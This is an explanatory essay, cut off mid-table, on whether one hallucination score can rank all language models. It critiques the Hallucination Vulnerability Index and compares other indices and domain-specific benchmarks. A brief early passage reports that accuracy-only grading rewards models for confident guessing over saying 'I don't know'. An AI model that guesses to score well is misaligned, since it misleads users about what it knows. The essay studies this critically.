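# Whether one hallucination score can serve all language models, present and future

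## What a hallucination score is, and what would make it uniform

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Some of what they write is false or has no basis in the document a user supplied, but it sounds as confident as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucination score measures how much of it a model produces.

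In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) proposed a Hallucination Vulnerability Index for ranking large language models (LLMs). They wrote that it would serve as "a uniform hallucination score for all the present and future LLMs". Whether any score could do this depends first on what it counts, and then on what "uniform" requires.

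### How a model comes to state falsehoods

Training explains much of why models hallucinate. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the text mentions it once or never, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. Yet a sentence that begins "She was born on" usually continues with a date, so the model writes a date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that producing only valid statements is harder than sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Where a model can't tell the two apart, it will therefore produce errors, even if its training text contained none. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the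 training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training removes many such errors but not all, which the paper attributes partly to tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who select models by their scores on such tests favor models that guess. A preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

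### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination has no settled definition. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) considered the most inclusive and standard definition to be generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits summarization and translation, where there is always a source to compare the output with. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, researchers started comparing the answers with facts about the world instead.

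A hallucination test might measure either of two properties. Faithfulness is agreement with a source text supplied to the model, and it is measured by a grounded test, in which the model must stay within that text. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. The usual test of factuality is closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is factual but not faithful. A user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it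 is true.

Ji and colleagues also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article never mentions China, the addition is extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) and the preprint by Kalai and colleagues later defined extrinsic hallucinations differently, as those that conflict with the training data or with reality.

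Now suppose that the sentence about China is true. Is it a hallucination?

Ji and colleagues count a true claim that a summary adds to its source article as a hallucination, though they grant that such additions can be helpful background. They are cautious because nobody can check the addition against the source. If "extrinsic" means "in conflict with reality", the addition is not a hallucination. For Liu and colleagues, the answer depends on which reference the evaluator has chosen. If the article is the sole authority, the truth of the claim is "unknown", and the addition is not a hallucination because their definition counts only claims that are false by the chosen reference. Rawte and colleagues label the remark that Paris is "also the world fashion capital", added to a correct answer about the capital of France, as a hallucination, but they leave that class of hallucination out of their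 index as too minor. A model that habitually adds true background would therefore score badly on one test and well on another.

Definitions also differ on whether confidence matters. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a broad definition that includes information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that the word should be kept for confident errors, so that neither "I don't know" nor a hedged wrong guess would count. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined it that way. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the gap is between what the same people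 believe and what they measured.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on how it is defined. Cossio presents a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the single correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever an answer exists. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, because the article does not count abstaining as hallucination.

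A definition of hallucination broad enough for most of this literature is content that a model presents as true or supported, but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Under this definition, the true sentence about China is a hallucination when the task is to summarize, but not when the task is to report facts.

### The six choices behind a single number

A hallucination rate is a count of hallucinations divided by some total. Suppose a closed-book test has ten questions, eight on geography and two on doses of medicines. A model answers five geography questions correctly, gets one geography question and both medical questions wrong, and declines to answer the other two. The obvious score is three in ten, or 30%. Anyone who reports that figure has made six choices: the prompts, the system settings, the unit counted, the scorer, the treatment of abstentions and the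 aggregation.

The choice of prompts has the most visible effect on the score. Replacing the harder geography questions with ones about capital cities would probably lower it, because capitals appear often in training text, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate on them. Ten questions about birthdays would raise it. Wording also matters. Kim and colleagues asked each of their questions in 30 paraphrases that added no information, and some wrong answers became correct under a different phrasing. If rephrasing would correct one of the three errors here, a tester who happened to use the better phrasing would report 20%.

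A hallucination score can also depend on the system's settings, including hidden instructions, access to search, and how randomly the model chooses each word. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 37 models with five methods of choosing words and found less hallucination with methods that stick to likely words than with those that draw at random. The effect on individual questions seems milder. When Kim and colleagues varied these settings, Llama models gave the same answer word for word only 34% of the time, but the label for the question (right, or which type of failure) agreed 85% of the time. At that rate, one or two of the ten labels might change between runs.

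The score also depends on what is counted. Suppose the eight attempted answers contain 20 sentences and 40 separate claims. Two of the wrong answers contain one false claim each, and the third contains two, in different sentences. Counting answers gives 3 in 10, or 30%. Counting sentences, as Rawte and colleagues do, gives 4 in 20, or 20%, and counting claims gives 4 in 40, or 10%. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two measures that use other units. One is the share of names in the output that do not appear in the reference document, and the other is the share of whole outputs that the document supports. Liu and colleagues point out that whoever designs a test of free text has to decide which claims to judge.

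A scorer also has to decide what is false. This may be a person, a trained detector, or a second language model acting as judge. Suppose one of the five right answers mentions in passing that the river once marked the border of a duchy, which the answer key doesn't mention. A lenient scorer would ignore the addition, but a strict one would count it as false, making the score 40%. Automatic scorers often disagree in this way. Kulkarni and colleagues compared six types and found that their verdicts correlated weakly, and that only GPT-4, used as a judge, matched human labels with any consistency. Even GPT-4 averaged only 0.74 on weighted F1, a measure of agreement on which random labels score between 0.50 and 0.56.

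An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The test has two abstentions. The hallucination rate is 3 in 10 if they stay in the total, 3 in 8 (37.5%) if they are dropped, and 5 in 10 if they count as failures. Some scorers treat abstentions in a way that nobody decided on. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models, which tended to abstain, scored badly on a measure of similarity to the source text but well with two other scorers. Some answers are also hard to classify as abstentions. Kim and colleagues count an answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1921" as an expression of uncertainty, while a scorer with an answer key may simply mark it wrong.

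The last step is aggregation, which turns many verdicts into one figure. Pooling all ten questions gives 30%. But a tester who cares equally about both subjects might work out a rate for each and average them. Geography has 1 error in 8 (12.5%), medicine has 2 in 2 (100%), and the average is about 56%. A tester who weighted each error by the harm it could do would get a third figure.

The prompts and settings change what the model writes, but the other four choices move this score between 10% and 56% for the same output. None of these scores is a mistake, but they can't be compared with one another, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which choices produced it.

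### What "uniform" can claim

A hallucination score is uniform in the weakest sense if the same procedure runs on every model. This is easy to achieve, since ten questions and a marking guide will work for anything that takes in text and returns text. It isn't worth much by itself, because a bad test can meet this standard too.

A stronger claim is that the score ranks today's models correctly. Testing that requires some idea of the correct order that doesn't come from the score itself. Kalai and colleagues report that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, slightly favors OpenAI's o4-mini over its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. GPT-5-mini is clearly better by share of wrong answers, but a score that treated every abstention as a failure would rank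 it second.

An even stronger claim is that a score means the same thing for different kinds of model. For example, 30% from a model that answers from memory would represent as much hallucination as 30% from a system that searches the web before it answers. Measurement specialists call this property measurement invariance, and ranking similar models correctly does not establish it. The last claim is that 30% will mean the same thing in five years as it does now, even though facts will have changed and newer models may have trained on the test questions.

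On a cohort-relative scale, a model's score depends on which other models were tested with it, so the score can change over time even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of questions, and the models tested with it average 30% with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. The model scores one standard deviation better than average. If the field later averages 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same model giving the same answers scores two standard deviations worse than average. Rawte and colleagues adjusted their index by the mean and spread of the 15 models they tested, and *FACTOID* (2024), which automated the index, kept that step. Such a scale can still rank models that are tested together. On a fixed scale, 20% stays 20% whichever other models are tested, but the questions can still become outdated.

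Two ideas from psychological testing help in judging any of these claims. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated, for instance with another annotator. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. Rawte and colleagues checked reliability using Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their annotators reached 0.79 on the type of hallucination in responses to New York Times prompts, and 0.62 on its severity in responses to prompts from the fact-checking site Politifact. Those are decent figures, but they don't show whether the remark about Paris should have counted as a hallucination, because annotators can agree perfectly in applying a questionable definition.

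A scorer can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. On two of their datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues found two automatic scorers that labeled every response a hallucination. Because most responses in those datasets were hallucinated, their labels largely matched those of better scorers, which made them look good. Evidence of validity takes more work to gather and comes in several kinds. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable people find a model's output, tested with 193 participants. The paper lists the kinds of validity evidence it has, such as whether the items cover known types of failure, and the kinds it still lacks. It claims to measure only perceived reliability, and output that people find reliable may still be false.

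People hold three positions on how much of this a score can deliver. The most ambitious is that one score can serve every model. The opposing view is that separate uses, such as summarizing documents and answering from memory, need separate scores. The intermediate proposal is to keep one scale while the tests change, by linking them. Linking means using models or questions that successive tests share to place all the results on that scale.

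## The case for one score for every model

A hospital choosing a model to draft letters, or a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is accurate enough to sell, has to compare models that different companies tested in different ways. On a ten-question test, the same answers can produce hallucination scores from 10% to 56%, depending on how the tester counts. A developer who can choose among those scores has good reason to publish the lowest. Requiring every developer to run one procedure and report one number would remove that choice.

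Companies that publish leaderboards, or public rankings of models, make a similar case to buyers. Vectara, which sells software for searching company documents, says its leaderboard lets enterprises compare models on a standardized benchmark. The *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, from the AI company kluster.ai, adds that upcoming regulations will require demonstrable accuracy standards. Both companies have a commercial interest in such rankings. Regulators could also require evidence of accuracy without requiring a single score, for example by setting one limit for summaries and another for medical questions.

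A better argument for a single score is that anyone choosing a model has to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and a published index makes one such weighting public, so other people can dispute it. Suppose a company wants one chatbot that summarizes documents and also answers questions from memory. Model A is better at the first task and model B at the second. Separate scores would show this accurately, but the company would still have to pick one model, and its choice would imply a view about how much each kind of error matters.

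Rawte and colleagues also argue that hallucination can occur in any task in which a model generates text, so they chose not to confine their study to one task. Kalai and colleagues' account of training gives this some support, since a process that leads a model to invent a birthday could also lead it to invent a court case. But one score is informative about all tasks only to the extent that models that do badly on one task also do badly on the rest, and a common cause doesn't guarantee that.

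The Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI) was meant to be that score. Rawte and colleagues presented it in December 2023 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and suggested it could serve as a rubric in AI policy. A good argument for having one score doesn't help if the score itself doesn't work, so the details of the HVI matter.

### The errors that the index counts

HVI is based on a dataset called HILT, short for HallucInation eLiciTation. Rawte and colleagues had 15 models write 5,000 passages each, 75,000 in all. The models ranged from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, to T5 and XLNet, two much smaller models from before the era of chat assistants. Half the prompts were New York Times tweets, which the researchers treated as true, and half were headlines from the fact-checking site Politifact, chosen because they were false.

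"The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models" calls a hallucination in response to a true prompt a "factual mirage" and one in response to a false prompt a "silver lining". It divides each into intrinsic and extrinsic, but doesn't use those words as Ji and colleagues do. An intrinsic factual mirage is a correct answer with something extra added, like the remark about Paris and fashion. An extrinsic one departs from the facts, as when a model wrote that the Eiffel Tower opened on the hundredth anniversary of "the European Civil War" (it was the French Revolution). For false prompts, the distinction depends on how convincing the story is. A model offered a weak explanation about a right-to-information policy when told that cell phone numbers were going public this month, which counts as intrinsic. Another response counts as extrinsic because the model supplied a date,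 50 guests and a saxophonist when told that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married.

The silver-lining half is an odd test for some of these models. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so a false article is a reasonable continuation of a false headline. A chat assistant is further trained to respond to people, and a user might expect it to object to the headline. The same prompt therefore tests rather different behavior in the two models.

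Each hallucinated sentence also goes into one of six categories with colorful names:

- "Acronym ambiguity" is a wrong expansion of an abbreviation.
- "Numeric nuisance" is a wrong figure, date or age.
- "Generated golem" is an invented person, such as a rescuer named Hasan Cetin in a story about the earthquake in Turkey.
- "Virtual voice" is an invented quotation.
- "Geographic erratum" is a wrong place. One model put the Pentagon on the itinerary of a British prime minister visiting India.
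- "Time wrap" mixes up periods, as when Barack Obama appears as president during the war in Ukraine.

Labelers also marked each error as mild, moderate or alarming, but the HVI formula doesn't use these labels. A reader could easily assume that it does, because *Factuality of Large Language Models* describes HVI as taking "a spectrum of factors into account", and severity would be an obvious factor to include.

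Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled each sentence, and a statistical tool combined their answers. To choose the workers, the researchers labeled 2,000 samples themselves and hired only people who matched those labels more than 90% of the time. The agreement figures come from three graduate students who labeled a tenth of the material. Their Fleiss's kappa for category was 0.78 on the Times prompts and 0.88 on the Politifact prompts, and they agreed less about severity. The scores were produced from the crowd workers' labels, and the students' agreement is weak evidence of how consistent those labels were.

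The paper's figures also need some care. Its table of HILT gives 33,168 intrinsic silver linings, exactly twice the sum of the six categories listed above it. If the categories are right, HILT has about 113,000 hallucinated sentences instead of the 129,000 that the paper reports. The text also describes a significant increase in invented quotations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the table of category scores shows a fall from 8 to 0 on both kinds of prompt. Neither slip would be serious alone, but together they are a reason to check the formula before relying on the ranking.

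### A formula that rewards the wrong errors

Apart from a summation sign, the published formula is:

HVI = 100/(2U) × [(N − N_EFM)(1 − P_EFM + δ1) + (N − N_ESL)(1 − P_ESL + δ2)]

The symbols stand for the following:

- U is the number of sentences the model wrote.
- N is the number of those sentences that contain a hallucination.
- N_EFM is the number of extrinsic factual mirages, and N_ESL the number of extrinsic silver linings.
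- P_EFM and P_ESL are the probabilities of those two errors. The paper doesn't define them further, but the natural reading is that each is a share of all sentences, so P_EFM = N_EFM/U.
- δ1 and δ2 are "damping factors" that adjust the score for how the model compares with the others. They start at zero.

The printed version also has a summation sign in which x runs from 1 to U, but x already stands for the model being scored, so the sum has no index of its own. Taken literally, the formula would add the same quantity once for every sentence, turning a score of 19 into about 19,000 on a scale meant to stop at 100.

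Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, of which 300 contain hallucinations: 100 extrinsic factual mirages, 80 extrinsic silver linings and 120 intrinsic errors of either kind. With both damping factors at zero, the first product is 200 × 0.9 = 180 and the second is 220 × 0.92 = 202.4. Their sum is 382.4, which multiplied by 100/2,000 gives an HVI of 19.1.

Suppose instead that 100 of the intrinsic errors had been extrinsic factual mirages. The model still has 300 hallucinations, but N_EFM is now 200. The first product falls to 100 × 0.8 = 80, and the index falls to 14.1. A higher HVI is supposed to mean greater vulnerability, so the model's score has improved.

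Rawte and colleagues consider extrinsic hallucinations more harmful, because nobody can verify them from the prompt, and they meant to leave intrinsic ones out of the score. But the formula as printed subtracts the extrinsic errors instead. One of its two subtractions removes extrinsic errors and neither removes intrinsic ones, so an intrinsic error counts twice as much. In 1,000 sentences, a model with 300 intrinsic errors and no others would score 30, and a model with only 300 extrinsic factual mirages would score 15.

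Adding an extrinsic error to the existing errors doesn't lower the score. In the first example, one more extrinsic factual mirage adds 0.036 points, because N rises too, while one more intrinsic error adds 0.091, about two and a half times as much. So every new error raises the score, and the supposedly harmless intrinsic errors raise it most.

The authors may have used a more sensible formula than the one they printed. Their description would fit a formula that added the extrinsic errors, and a misplaced minus sign is an easy mistake. The HILT table pools all 15 models, so readers can't recompute any one model's score from it, and the code for the index doesn't appear to have been released. Without that code, nobody outside the project can tell whether the equation or the ranking reflects what the authors intended.

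### Scores that move when another model joins

The damping factors cause a separate problem that correcting the subtraction wouldn't solve. Rawte and colleagues first compute every model's HVI with the factors at zero. They take the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the results, set each model's factors to μ ± rank × σ, and compute the scores again. The paper doesn't specify when to add and when to subtract, whether the best or the worst model ranks first, or whether μ is a fraction or a number of points. Under any reading, a model's final score depends on which other models are scored with it.

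This small example assumes that μ and σ are fractions, that the operation is always addition, and that the model with the lowest first-pass score gets rank 1. Model A is the one above that scored 19.1. Models B, C and D each wrote 1,000 sentences and made 300, 410 and 100 errors respectively, all intrinsic. The first test covers A, B and C together, and D arrives later.

| Model | First-pass score | Final score among A, B and C | Final score after D joins |
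|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| B | 30.0 | 45.6 | 49.6 |
| C | 41.0 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| D | 10.0 | n/a | 13.8 |

In the group of three, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so A's factor is 0.30 + 1 × 0.11 = 0.41. When D joins, the mean falls to 0.25, the standard deviation rises to about 0.13, and A drops to second place. A's factor becomes about 0.52, and its score rises from 27.7 to 30.0 even though its output hasn't changed. If a regulator had banned models that score above 28, A would have become illegal when D joined.

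Multiplying by rank makes the problem worse as the group grows. With the same mean and standard deviation, the worst model's factor would be 0.30 + 15 × 0.11 = 1.95 in a group of 15 models and 11.3 in a group of 100. Two models with nearly identical first-pass scores also get factors a full standard deviation apart, only because one has to rank below the other.

The paper then rescales the results to run from 0 to 100, using a method "similar to" two standard ones, which it names without choosing between them. One of these, min-max normalization, always gives the best model in the group 0 and the worst 100, even if every model halves its errors.

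With scores like these, a regulator could publish a ranking of the models, or republish every score whenever a company released a new model, but it couldn't use HVI to set a fixed limit.

### A score that needed 131,000 human judgments per model

The case for a permanent index also depends on easy updates. Rawte and colleagues compare HVI with a Stanford project that graded AI companies on 12 aspects of compliance with the draft EU AI Act. The Stanford team assigned its grades by hand and had to grade again whenever the models changed, while HVI was "auto-computable".

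A computer can calculate the score once the errors have been counted, but crowd workers did the counting. The follow-up paper *FACTOID* states that the original approach "relied entirely on manual annotation". It also states that HILT contains 492,000 sentences, or about 33,000 per model. With four workers labeling every sentence, adding one model in the same way would take about 131,000 human judgments, which is more work than grading a company on 12 aspects.

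The paper lists several limitations. Labelers could give a sentence only one category, even if it contained both a wrong date and a wrong event. New kinds of hallucination might emerge as models advance. As an example, the paper cites work in which a model gave French nationality to a nonexistent man called Jung Lee, though it suggests this one would fit under invented people. It also acknowledges that 15 models can't represent a field in which new ones constantly appear, and promises to keep the dataset and the index open to updates by others.

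These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim to cover all future models. If later models make a new category of error, leaving it out of HVI would make them look better than they are, and adding it would mean relabeling the old passages. A more basic problem is that the argument for HVI was that hallucination occurs in every text task, but HILT contains only one task, writing a passage from a tweet or headline about the news. No model had to summarize a document, so HVI tests factuality, and only on the kinds of subjects that newspapers and fact-checkers cover.

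### What became of the index

The same research group tried to replace the human labelers with an automated score, HVI_auto. *FACTOID*, first released as a preprint in 2024, introduced it and again promised one score for all present and future models. To compute it, the researchers give a model 2,500 prompts from HILT and retrieve web documents about each subject. A trained detector then classifies whether those documents support or refute what the model wrote, marks the words that conflict, and assigns a type of error. In the version published in 2025, *FACTOID* reports that this detector is 40% more accurate than standard methods for checking whether one text supports another. Its accuracy is lowest on errors of time, at 66%.

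HVI_auto adds errors instead of subtracting them:

HVI_auto = 100/U × (δ_BN × H_BN + δ_TI × H_TI + δ_IF × H_IF + δ_P × H_P)

Here each H is the number of errors of one type: bothersome numbers, temporal issues, imaginary figures and places. The printed equation again has a summation sign over x, which the version here omits by treating each H as a total. If the δ factors are held constant, more errors of any type now mean a higher score, so HVI_auto corrects the worst fault of the original. But the δ factors still depend on the group of models, and that group changed when the model Falcon replaced GPT-3. That swap alone would have changed the other 14 scores.

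The list of errors changed as well. *FACTOID* explains that it discarded "a few rare categories", leaving the four in the formula. But invented quotations, by far the most common type in HILT at about 42,500 of the 113,000 errors, no longer have their own category. The new category of imaginary figures would cover a quotation from a person who doesn't exist. It wouldn't obviously cover the original paper's example, a false quotation attributed to the head of Pfizer. So HVI and HVI_auto are different scales, despite the shared name.

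The resulting ranking is hard to believe. Falcon has the worst score, at 80, and GPT-4 gets 46. XLNet, a 2019 model a tiny fraction of GPT-4's size, does slightly better at 45. T5 gets 33, and T0, a close relative of T5, gets the best score, 32, but nobody choosing a model to answer questions would pick T0 over GPT-4 based on these scores. A model that writes short or vague sentences gives a detector few names and dates to refute, which might explain the order, though *FACTOID* doesn't test that explanation. If so, the index partly measures how many specific claims a model makes.

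GPT-4's score of 46 is also hard to interpret. With every δ set to 1, HVI_auto would be the number of detected errors per hundred sentences. The published scores average about 56, but human labelers found hallucinations in only about 26% of the sentences in HILT. The δ factors, the detector and the newly generated passages could each explain some of the gap. A buyer who took 46 to mean that nearly half of GPT-4's sentences were false would probably be badly misled.

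A third version covers models that describe images. In *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 2,000 captions of news photographs and sorted the errors into eight types, each with a fixed severity. Mistaking Sam Altman for Sergey Brin, for example, is rated alarming, while miscounting the people in a picture is rated low. The formula gives each severity level its own weight, which is better than ignoring severity. But the weights again come from the mean, standard deviation and ranks of the group, so the method doesn't guarantee that an alarming error counts more than a low one. The paper also refers to eight models but ranks only three: Kosmos-2 at 54, MiniGPT-v2 at 48 and Sphinx at 39. With a group that small, adding a fourth model could change the results a lot.

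That paper reports annotators' agreement on the category of error as 0.7846 by Fleiss's kappa and 0.8499 by a related measure. The original HVI paper gives the same two figures, to four decimal places, for different text, different categories and different annotators. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the authors should explain it. A copying error is the most innocent explanation.

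The HVI papers promised public leaderboards that would stay open to the research community, but no maintained one appears to exist. They also promised a uniform score for future models. So far, the score has covered a few groups of models, most of them now obsolete, and its three versions can't be compared with one another.

### Galileo's index

Galileo, a company that develops tools for evaluating AI, made a separate attempt at about the same time. Its *Hallucination Index* (2023) ranked 11 models, including several versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Galileo said it created the index because nobody had a consistent set of metrics for hallucination.

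Galileo's solution was more modest than HVI. It tested the models on questions without documents, questions with documents, and long-form writing, using seven existing datasets. It scored answers from memory for correctness and answers based on documents for whether they stuck to the text. Both scores came from ChainPoll, a method that uses a language model as the judge. For each type of task, Galileo averaged a model's scores within each dataset and then averaged the datasets. On questions without documents, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came first with 0.77 (higher is better), followed by a version of GPT-3.5 with 0.74. Each result depends only on the model's own scores, so adding a twelfth model would not change the other 11 models' results.

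Galileo called this an index, but it published a separate ranking for each type of task instead of combining them. It also advised buyers to find the task nearest their own, take the three best models, add any others that looked promising, and test them all again on their own real data. That advice is sensible, but it implies that the published score can't settle the choice, and that a hospital, for example, would still have to run its own test.

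Keeping the index up to date also seems to have been difficult. Galileo planned quarterly updates, but the project's GitHub page dates its last rankings to November 15, 2023. beam's *rungalileo/hallucination-index*, an automated profile of the project, labels it "dying" and reports that nobody had changed its files for nine months. This is weak evidence, since Galileo could have published newer rankings elsewhere. But it suggests that a company with a commercial reason to maintain an index turned to other work, and a university group would have even less money for the job.

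### What a repaired index would need

Most of HVI's faults are in its execution. The simplest repair is to choose a weight for each level of severity in advance and add up the weighted errors. If a mild error counts 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and an alarming one 1, a model with 150 mild, 100 moderate and 50 alarming errors in 1,000 sentences would score 13.75 out of 100. If 50 of the moderate errors were alarming instead, the score would be 16.25. This score would go up when errors got worse, and it wouldn't change when another company released a model.

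Someone would still have to justify the weights, as with any composite score. The graduate students also agreed least on severity, so a score that relied heavily on it would reflect their disagreements. Equal weights avoid this problem, but they count a wrong middle initial as much as a wrong dose.

The publisher can drop the damping factors. If it wants to show how a model compares with others, it can print the rank in a separate column. If it wants a scale centered on a typical model, it can fix the mean and standard deviation of one reference group. Adding future models would then leave the scale unchanged, although the publisher would still have to link scores from the old and new questions once the questions had to change.

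A repaired index would also need broader material. News prompts can't stand in for summaries, legal research or medical advice, and an index that claims to cover every text task should include several of these kinds. It would also have to prevent a model from getting the best score by generating very little, as T0 may have done on HVI_auto. Its publisher would have to release the code, the labels and the results for each model. With those, a reader could have found the subtraction in the HVI formula and checked in an afternoon whether it affected the ranking.

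Repairs of this kind would produce a competent average, but a harder objection comes from medicine. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey consider models that answer clinical questions from a bundle of evidence. The usual test measures the share of a model's claims that the evidence supports. They point out that this figure can't distinguish a model that uses the evidence from one whose training already matched the patients. They instead run identical prompts, changing only the evidence, and their index measures how much of the model's hallucination the right evidence removes.

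Suppose two models each hallucinate on 10% of claims when they have the evidence. Without it, the first hallucinates on 40% and the second still on 10%. Evidence removes three quarters of the first model's errors and none of the second's. The two get the same score on the usual test, but a hospital with unusual patients should worry much more about the second, which may be ignoring the records. To see the difference, the hospital needs both the rate with evidence and the rate without it. Averaging the two rates would give 25% for the first model and 10% for the second, which would make the second look better.

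## The case for separate scores for separate uses

A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about its patients will learn little from a test built on news headlines. Because of cases like this, people who oppose a single hallucination score want a separate score for each use, so that buyers can look up the one relevant to them.

In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that each test should be specific to one field, such as medicine or election law, and that experts in the field should help build it from the start. This is what they mean by "domain-contextualized".

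### The argument for tests built by experts

Their argument begins with the harm false answers do. A voter who has moved to another state might ask a chatbot when early voting starts. In separate work, Hughes and Rivera had recorded models giving wrong dates in reply to such questions. Even when they asked which links to click on an official website to find the date, a model listed pages that didn't exist. Fluent text sounds expert, so people who can't check it tend to trust it.

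The next premise is that developers improve their models on the skills that popular tests measure, mostly narrow ones such as geometry, causal reasoning and the rules of board games. Norman and colleagues claim that models tuned to these tests hallucinate more on other tasks, but they cite other researchers for this and don't measure it themselves.

Supporters of separate scores also argue that teams can't write a good test for a field they don't know. A machine-learning researcher can make up difficult medical questions but won't know which mistakes would lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. If that is right, each field needs its own test, written with experts in that field.

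Such a test should also be repeatable, so that developers can run it privately as often as they like. Otherwise they have to keep submitting models to a public ranking, where a team that submits often enough can get a good score by luck. In 2015, one team claimed a 10.2% improvement in an image-recognition contest after submitting 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. Finally, the test should be open, so that anyone can see the questions, the code and the scores. But openness makes it easy for developers to train on the questions, a risk that Vectara avoids by keeping its articles private.

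Norman and colleagues would publish a collection of tests instead of a single number. Each test would come with its questions, its scoring code and every model's scores. They compare this to the list of side effects on a medicine label.

Cost is the most obvious objection. The paper puts expert advice at several hundred dollars an hour, and knowledge of one field rarely helps in another. At $400 an hour and 15 minutes a question, each question would cost $100. Norman and colleagues reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same questions for years. They call expertise "evergreen", which seems too generous for one of their two fields, since state legislatures often change election rules. They also expect companies to pay for too few open tests, because competitors could use them too. They hope volunteers will maintain the tests, as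 they do open-source software.

Someone could accept all of this and still want one number. A publisher could build an expert test for each of 20 fields and average the results. The average would mislead a buyer only if models that do well in one field or task often do badly in another, which the paper doesn't test.

### The doctor who scored worse than GPT-3.5

The paper instead offers a small case study. Norman and colleagues put 64 questions about elections and medicine to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. A political consultant helped write the election questions and supplied the correct answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources and brought in a physician only to answer them.

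An automatic scorer then graded the experts' answers as well as the model's. One of its measures was a Total Hallucination Score, on which higher is worse:

Total Hallucination Score = claims − (references + disclaimers + framing)

"Claims" is the number of statements per 100 words that look like verifiable facts, and "references" is the number of mentions of real-world evidence. The other two terms measure how often a text includes a statement that it is fiction, and both were zero throughout.

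On elections, the consultant scored 9.2 and GPT-3.5 scored 11.0, as expected. On medicine, the physician made 14.9 claims per 100 words and cited nothing, so he scored 14.9. GPT-3.5 made 5.0 claims with 1.8 references per 100 words and scored 3.2, so by this measure the physician hallucinated more than four times as much as the model.

Norman and colleagues point out that this can't be true. When they asked the physician, he explained that doctors don't cite sources to patients. When they pressed him to name the source he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". They conclude that experts have to be present from the beginning, and a physician who had helped design the scoring might well have caught the problem.

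But a worse fault is that the formula doesn't measure whether claims are true. If the scorer accepted the references as real, a 100-word answer with five false claims and two invented references would score 3, slightly better than GPT-3.5 did. That makes the formula as useless for elections as it is for medicine, even though it happened to put the election answers in a sensible order. A similar objection applies to the paper's definition of hallucination, which includes any unqualified statement that an expert judges to be unverified. A statement can be unverified because it lacks a source, so a doctor who tells a patient something true, without qualification or a citation, seems to meet the definition.

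The case study is good evidence that a score can fail when it is applied to a new profession, but it tested only one model, so it can't show whether models rank differently in different fields.

### Whether the tests agree

Tests of the same property should agree, which measurement specialists call convergent validity. If hallucination is one quantity, a model that misstates documents less often than other models should also misstate facts from memory less often.

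Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google, ran 15 models on four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, and their results make this easy to check. The grounded test requires long answers based only on a supplied document. The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, chosen partly because they were difficult for several open models. The third test lets the model use a search tool, and the fourth has about 1,500 questions about images. Judge models mark the responses, and the scores below are the percentages marked accurate.

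| Model | Average | Grounded | Closed-book | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
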